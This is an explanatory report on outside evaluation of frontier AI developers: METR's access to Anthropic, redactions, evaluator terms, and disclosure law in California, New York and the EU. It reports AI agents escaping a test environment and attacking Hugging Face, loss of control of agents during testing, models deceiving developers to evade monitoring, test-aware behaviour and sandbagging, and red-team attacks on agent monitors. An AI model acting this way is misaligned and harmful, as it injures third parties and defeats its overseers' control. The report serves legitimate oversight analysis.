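Anthropic's published technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still have seen a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The internal models' scores made that interpretation hard to defend.

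A few scores and dates were enough to change the estimate. METR neither asked for nor received access to try the models, Brinsa reports. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three recent models that METR knew only as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, codenames that Anthropic had substituted for its internal ones.

Detail mattered more for the harder question of whether anything was likely to slow progress over the next 12 months. METR saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would do so. But its view of these possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detailed information, and it was not confident in its final answer. If METR had stopped earlier, it might have published a different conclusion, and more information might have changed its view again.

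METR treated some other internal information as very weak evidence. In informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat service, staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. But they had answered by clicking an emoji, and a researcher who sets up experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait just as long for the computers to run them.

Almost all of METR's evidence came from Anthropic, the company it was assessing, which could also refuse individual requests. The interviews gave METR some chance to notice inconsistencies, and nothing suggests that Anthropic falsified anything. But METR had no independent source for the scores of models that only Anthropic could run.

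### The evidence that Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended on the redacted information. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions.

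METR therefore included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It says that the table and notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. METR could publish the estimates already described, with their intervals, and summaries of the interviews and polls. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions removed the analysis of bottlenecks, and KSL reports that they also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

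Even a list of what a report leaves out can reveal confidential information. METR found some redactions hard to describe without disclosing the information it had agreed to withhold. For example, if a table listed a particular training method as redacted, a competitor would learn that the method was worth investigating.

METR acknowledged that the public could not assess the evidence or reconcile it with evidence from elsewhere. Readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal" (quoted in Brinsa). Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Redacting ambiguous evidence creates a harder problem for readers than redacting a clear measurement, because another competent evaluator might have reached a different conclusion from the same records.

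Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". That would increase the danger METR was trying to measure. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but was still weighing it.

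The roadmap argument is serious, since a research method that doubles one company's speed could presumably help its rivals too. It is also convenient for Anthropic, which would want to keep such a method from competitors even if it posed no danger. Outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material was withheld because of danger and how much because of competition. In its favour, Anthropic let METR publish an unwelcome headline, and McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

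Neither reason would prevent a second evaluator or a government agency from reading the redacted evidence in confidence. If that reader independently reached the same conclusion, the public would not need to rely as much on METR's word, and competitors would learn nothing more. However, one more organisation would hold the secrets.

An evaluator can also judge the redactions if that is part of its job. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read both the redacted and unredacted drafts and judged the redactions justified on balance. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public could not see, but METR's review of that report did not consider whether Anthropic should have published them.

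### Whether the findings corrected anything

METR used its access to check Anthropic's public statements. In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic had acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. Brinsa compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true factor was above two.

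METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public wording was therefore accurate for that indicator, but "roughly two" would have been more informative. Nothing in the sentence was false, so an outsider could not have spotted the problem from the public report alone.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. It also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (quoted by KSL). Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a post quoted by Mowshowitz, saying it looked to her as if the threshold had already been crossed.

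Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. Under its safety policy, the threshold applies whether the speed-up is observed or expected. Anthropic said it based its decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

The order of events doesn't establish that METR caused the announcement, so this isn't clear evidence that oversight worked. Anthropic had the same data and more. On the day METR published, McCandlish had already promised a company report on where Anthropic stood against its policy, along with new safety and security measures. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Its announcement did not accept METR's view that the July models might already have crossed the threshold.

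In an earlier review, in May 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claims about automated research. METR criticised the staff survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and said the argument did not account for the possibility of substantial acceleration. By August Anthropic was publicly reporting a significant speed-up, though METR thought Anthropic was still understating it. It is similarly unclear whether Anthropic was responding to the criticism or the speed-up had become harder to overlook.

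METR's review of a report on possible sabotage by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model came closer to a correction that outsiders could follow. METR reviewed a version dated 11 February 2026 and another it received on 3 March. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version in line with the second, and promised a new review if any changes materially affected its opinions. An evaluator with two dated versions can see what a company changed, although it may still not know why.

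Evaluators can also look for faults that a company can repair without telling the public how the faults work. In March, METR reported that one of its employees had found several new vulnerabilities after spending three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents. In October, it reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A company can learn from such findings which part of its monitoring fails and needs repair. Somebody would have to attack the system again to confirm that the repair worked.

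Timing limits what any of these reviews can correct. The finding about July's models appeared in November. By then, Anthropic had finished training two more, one in August or September and the other in September or October. In the terms of the data-rate theorem, feedback has to arrive faster when the thing it measures is growing faster. If progress doubles in speed, a review that arrives three months late is less useful than before, because the models have changed as much as they used to in six months.

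### The terms companies now offer

The terms of access became a public dispute in October 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared the findings would leak trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, which cites the agency's report from earlier that week. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open in its talks. Another said the difficulty is that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks.

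On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about limits on access and about redactions. Anthropic announced its own terms the next day. It is developing three tiers:

1. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report.
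2. Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which they can challenge in public.
3. Those in the third tier have access similar to an employee's and much the same publication rights as the second. METR is the only one so far.

Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and access roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that bank regulators station permanently inside large banks. The comparison fits their access but not their authority, because Anthropic can choose its evaluators and a bank can't choose its regulator.

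In mid-November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a defined scope of work. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator can see | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|
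| Four-company pilot, February to March 2026 | Internal models with their chains of thought, and confidential information about their use | Redaction of any non-public information; silent exit |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Internal data and staff, but not the unreleased models themselves | Redaction of any non-public information |
| Anthropic, first tier | Material for a narrow question | Approval of the publication |
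| Anthropic, second tier | More information | Redactions, which the evaluator can challenge publicly |
| Anthropic, third tier | Roughly what an internal risk team sees | Narrowly defined redactions, which the evaluator can challenge publicly |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Material within an agreed scope | Redaction of confidential information; requests for delay |

Anthropic's third tier comes closest to METR's proposal, but its value depends on how the company interprets "narrowly defined". UA.News lists customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture as the categories Anthropic may remove, while Reuters describes the same three as off limits to METR from the start. Most of what Anthropic withheld from the acceleration report does not obviously belong in any of these categories. The causes of a research speed-up might include some details of architecture,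 but also better experiments, hiring or how staff use AI. McCandlish says the acceleration assessment was separate from the new arrangement, so Anthropic and METR have yet to show how the narrower rule works on a disputed finding.

The right to challenge a redaction publicly gives the company a reason not to redact too much, even if the evaluator can't say what is missing, because METR could tell readers that it considers a redaction unjustified. This works only if METR is willing to use the right, and in the pilot it avoided pressing objections partly to protect its relations with the companies.

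OpenAI's right to ask for a delay could be harmless if publication is held up for a week, but serious if the delay lasts several months. A company may need time to repair a vulnerability before attackers read about it, but a finding about the pace of research can go out of date before it is published.

Experts told Reuters that they also worried about independence, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. UA.News reports that both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, have signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations. Companies that agree to be evaluated could still pick a lenient evaluator. A regulator could reduce that risk by choosing the evaluator itself from a list of qualified ones, so that evaluators didn't depend on the companies they review to invite them back.

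### The evaluator as a target

Sharing secrets with an evaluator gives attackers another place to steal them from. On 31 August 2026, during its assessment of Anthropic, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In the first, attackers stole an API key, a credential that lets software use a company's models, but the key worked only for public models. In the second, attackers methodically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers did not reach sensitive information in either incident.

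The known damage was small, and METR disclosed the incidents itself. But the potential harm is growing as METR learns more. It now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so someone who broke into its records might learn about both rivals. An employee who left for either company would also take knowledge of the other.

Having evaluators work on Anthropic's laptops in Anthropic's offices should reduce the first risk if the most sensitive records stay there. IAEA safeguards allow a similar arrangement for sensitive plant designs. But evaluators can still remember what they read, so a company might reasonably limit how many of them see its most valuable methods, even though a second independent reader would make the findings more credible.

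### When the public gets a warning but no method

In one recent case, a discovery led to action although the public learned almost nothing about it. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first, did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods.

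The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American *post-quantum* standards, encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Both decided to switch to those standards earlier than planned, in the first half of 2027. Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to switch sooner too.

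The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. It too saw no immediate threat. The public therefore did not have to rely only on the companies' claims. The agency was not a wholly separate source, because the American government had told it about the discovery, but neither company had chosen it as a reviewer.

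This small amount of disclosure was enough because the repair did not depend on the details. A network owner can move to the newer standards without knowing which older algorithm is weak or how the attack works, just as the overseer of the 1,000-dial machine could reset every dial without finding the wrong one. Outsiders have no comparable repair they can make themselves in response to Anthropic's acceleration. They would have to persuade the company or a government to act, and for that they may need evidence as well as a verdict.

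The case for secrecy is also stronger in cryptography, since anyone who learned the method might be able to use it against systems that had not yet switched. But secrecy leaves a network owner who can't replace everything at once without a way to know what to replace first. Investors couldn't tell which systems were affected either, and the price of Bitcoin, which relies on cryptography, fell sharply. The Financial Times then reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. That probably reassured banks, but publicly clearing an algorithm also leaves attackers with fewer to search.

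## What the law lets AI developers withhold, and from whom

METR could read Anthropic's records only because Anthropic agreed, but a legislature can require disclosure without a company's consent. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish some safety information and send more to the state. The European Union has similar rules, and New York's are due to take effect on 1 January 2027. These laws let developers withhold some facts from the public, and some from the government too.

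### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, meaning those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires four kinds of document from them:

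| Document | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Framework for managing catastrophic risks | The public | Reviewed at least once a year; material changes published and justified within 30 days |
| Report on a new model, with summaries of its risk assessments | The public | By the time of release |
| Summary of risks from models the company uses internally | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets |
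| Report of a critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |

A developer can redact the two public documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

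Suppose a model helped testers carry out 7 of 20 simulated attacks (the numbers are invented). The developer could black out the 7 and write "test result, removed for public safety". Readers would know a result was missing, but not whether it was 1 or 19.

SB 53 gives readers no procedure for challenging a redaction. Only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties, perhaps by arguing that an unnecessary redaction makes the document non-compliant. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. The developer also has no duty to publish the redacted passage once the reason for redacting it no longer applies.

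Journalists can't use California's public records law to obtain the confidential reports either, because SB 53 exempts those reports from it. The Office of Emergency Services must limit the internal-use reports to staff who need to see them. Even those staff receive only a summary of each assessment, without the test results behind it.

### Which incidents a developer must report

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report this. Under the law, loss of control and theft of a model's weights count as critical safety incidents only if they cause death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the law defines that as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or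 more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack might qualify, depending on what the agents did to avoid detection.

The deadline also runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, the company says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. A shorter deadline would not have helped during those days.

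OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but a month after disclosing the attack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, likewise concludes that California still has to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### New York and the European Union

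New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. The main difference for disclosure is that developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, instead of 15 days. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups both laws with a newer one in Illinois, all built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Because the New York act is not yet in force, nobody has tested its limits on secrecy.

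The EU's AI Act gives its regulator access to much more information than it gives the public. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, using the European Commission's template. They may keep their technical documentation private, but the Commission's AI Office can ask for it.

A voluntary code of practice adds detail for the most powerful models. Developers that sign it send the AI Office a report on each model's risks, tests and safeguards, redacted only where national security law requires it. They publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and can leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

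Articles 91 and 92 of the act let the AI Office demand documents beyond the report and, if those are insufficient, evaluate the model. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. These powers are much closer to an arms inspector's than anything in SB 53.

In return, Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code. They can request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. Deletion reduces the damage from a later break-in, but it could make an old finding harder to re-examine.

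An outsider can ask the Commission for a model report under the EU's general law on access to documents, and can challenge a refusal in court. The Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure, so the request may well fail. California's public records exemption rules out such a request entirely.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The powers are four months old, so it is not yet clear how the AI Office will use them against a developer that resists.

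### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a short agreement on AI safety. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended.
2. A team inside the company checks that the controls work.
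3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. A committee of independent board members receives the findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord requires the findings to reach the board, but not the public or the government. It does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. It also does not specify which records an auditor can see. A company could therefore keep its promise even if its contract with the auditor bans publication, so the terms that METR and others negotiate still matter as much as before.

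The accord is voluntary. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it. *Incumbent Advantage*, from the newsletter AI Central, notes that the accord has no deadlines or penalties and argues that the companies already did everything it asks. The newsletter also warns that if Congress later turns the accord into law, the companies will have written rules that suit them and burden smaller competitors. The warning about future legislation is fair, but an outside audit with no public report could still help a board that wants to find its company's mistakes.

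The White House is also withholding the rules of a separate federal programme from the public. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) writes that an executive order of June 2026 directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. In August, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would know the framework's details.

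The framework can't be secret just to hide test questions from developers, because the developers have seen it and the public hasn't. There may be security reasons for keeping parts of it secret, but the secrecy prevents outsiders from judging whether the government is asking the right questions.

### Whether anyone can check a disclosure

A disclosure rule may require the wrong information, fail to ensure that disclosures are true, or produce accurate information that changes nothing. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* calls these the specification, enforcement and outcome gaps. It studies rules about training data, including California's AB 2013, a separate law that requires developers to post summaries of their datasets.

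A person may want to know whether a developer trained a model on their personal data. AB 2013 requires the developer to state whether its datasets contain any personal information, but for a large language model, the person would learn almost nothing from that statement. They would need to submit their details and get a yes or no answer, which no current rule requires developers to provide. A regulator would also need access to the dataset to verify the answer.

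SB 53 has a similar gap. A developer must summarise how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model, but the law doesn't require it to use any. It could comply by reporting that it used none. That would be useful for readers to know, but they still wouldn't have an independent check of the model.

Enforcement of American food labelling has been weak, even though anyone can check a label by buying a tin and sending it to a laboratory. In 1994, the Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48 per cent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later abandoned random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. An AI regulator's job is harder because it can't find out what a company trained a model on just by buying access to the model.

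Honest disclosure can also be expensive for a developer. A company that admits using copyrighted books may be sued for far more than the penalty for leaving them out. California would probably enforce AB 2013 through a law that caps that penalty at $2,500 per violation. Stronger penalties would help only if someone could detect the omission.

Published safety frameworks have also been hard to judge. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that companies had sometimes weakened their commitments without clear justification, and that outsiders had little basis for deciding whether current practices were adequate. SB 53 now requires companies to publish a justification for material changes. This makes weakened commitments easier to notice, but outsiders still can't see whether a company follows its remaining commitments.

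Accurate disclosure may not be enough if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. A company could publish every test result for a frontier model like this and still mislead itself and its readers about how the model behaves in use. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, contrasts such models with COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS is secret but simple, so a statistician who could see how it works could assess it.

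Rost argues more broadly that disclosure becomes less effective as AI systems become more capable than their overseers. This claim rests on one person's ratings of six oversight arrangements, and the arrangements for the most capable systems also tended to have the weakest institutions. Still, the auditors who misclassified four of five models in the sandbagging game had far more access than any of these laws give the public.

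### The case against telling everyone

The agents that attacked Hugging Face used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Publishing a full account before the flaw was fixed could have helped other attackers use it. California's legislature gave a similar reason for keeping incident reports confidential, saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

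Rivals could benefit from disclosure too, as Sam McCandlish argued in defence of Anthropic's redactions. Companies might also write less down or run fewer tests under a broad disclosure rule, since they can't be forced to publish results they never obtained.

These are good reasons to keep a working attack or a training method out of a public report. They are much weaker reasons to withhold it from a regulator that has to protect secrets, though the regulator's files could also leak. The danger also often fades. Once everyone has fixed a software flaw, an account of how the agents found it mostly helps people trying to prevent the next escape.

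### What an insider can report

An employee who wrote or read the original document knows what was redacted. Suppose a developer commits in its framework not to release a model that succeeds in more than 5 of 20 simulated attacks, then releases one that succeeded in 7 and redacts the result. The public sees only a redaction that looks lawful. The employee can tell the Attorney General that the developer violated SB 53 by breaking its own framework, and can identify the document that proves it. The state can then demand that document instead of searching the company's records.

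SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The developer can't use a contract to stop them from reporting. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their being punished, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway.

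Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports every quarter with officers and directors other than those accused in the report.

SB 53's special protections don't cover an engineer on another team who happens to see the hidden result, though California's general whistleblower law covers employees who report violations to the government. SB 53 also doesn't protect a leak to a newspaper. The EU's whistleblower rules, which apply to breaches of the AI Act, protect people who go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report.

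Insiders can't report what they don't notice, and many will stay silent to protect their careers or their shares in the company. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised information each year about reports from protected employees, which should give the first indication of how many come forward.

### Enforcement so far

No court is known to have imposed a penalty under SB 53. The largest case about AI safety disclosures was brought under older laws. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging unfair competition and public nuisance. The state says OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models.

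The state had already subpoenaed OpenAI for more information than the company had published. According to the complaint, OpenAI replied with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. If that is accurate, even subpoenas from the state's attorney general didn't produce the unredacted records.

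OpenAI disputes that it has been secretive. A spokesman told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and would keep sharing information with the Attorney General. OpenAI also says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that no court has ruled on any of these claims.

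California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted only 80 incidents, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted every customer who received a misleading statement. The state also wants the court to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from any misconduct, which could matter much more.

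Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, took a similar route on 12 November, when they sued five AI developers in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Under that law, private plaintiffs must show they lost money or property, and they can't collect civil penalties. But if the case goes forward, the nonprofits could ask the court to make the developers hand over internal documents, and a judge could decide which ones to keep from the public.

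The federal government may also compel the disclosure of some records. AI Central, a newsletter, reports that on 30 September the Federal Trade Commission disclosed an investigation into how OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies contain their models and what they disclose about incidents. The agency reportedly plans to compel testimony from OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. That would give investigators another way to get information that the companies shared with METR in confidence, but it could also make companies more reluctant to share such information.
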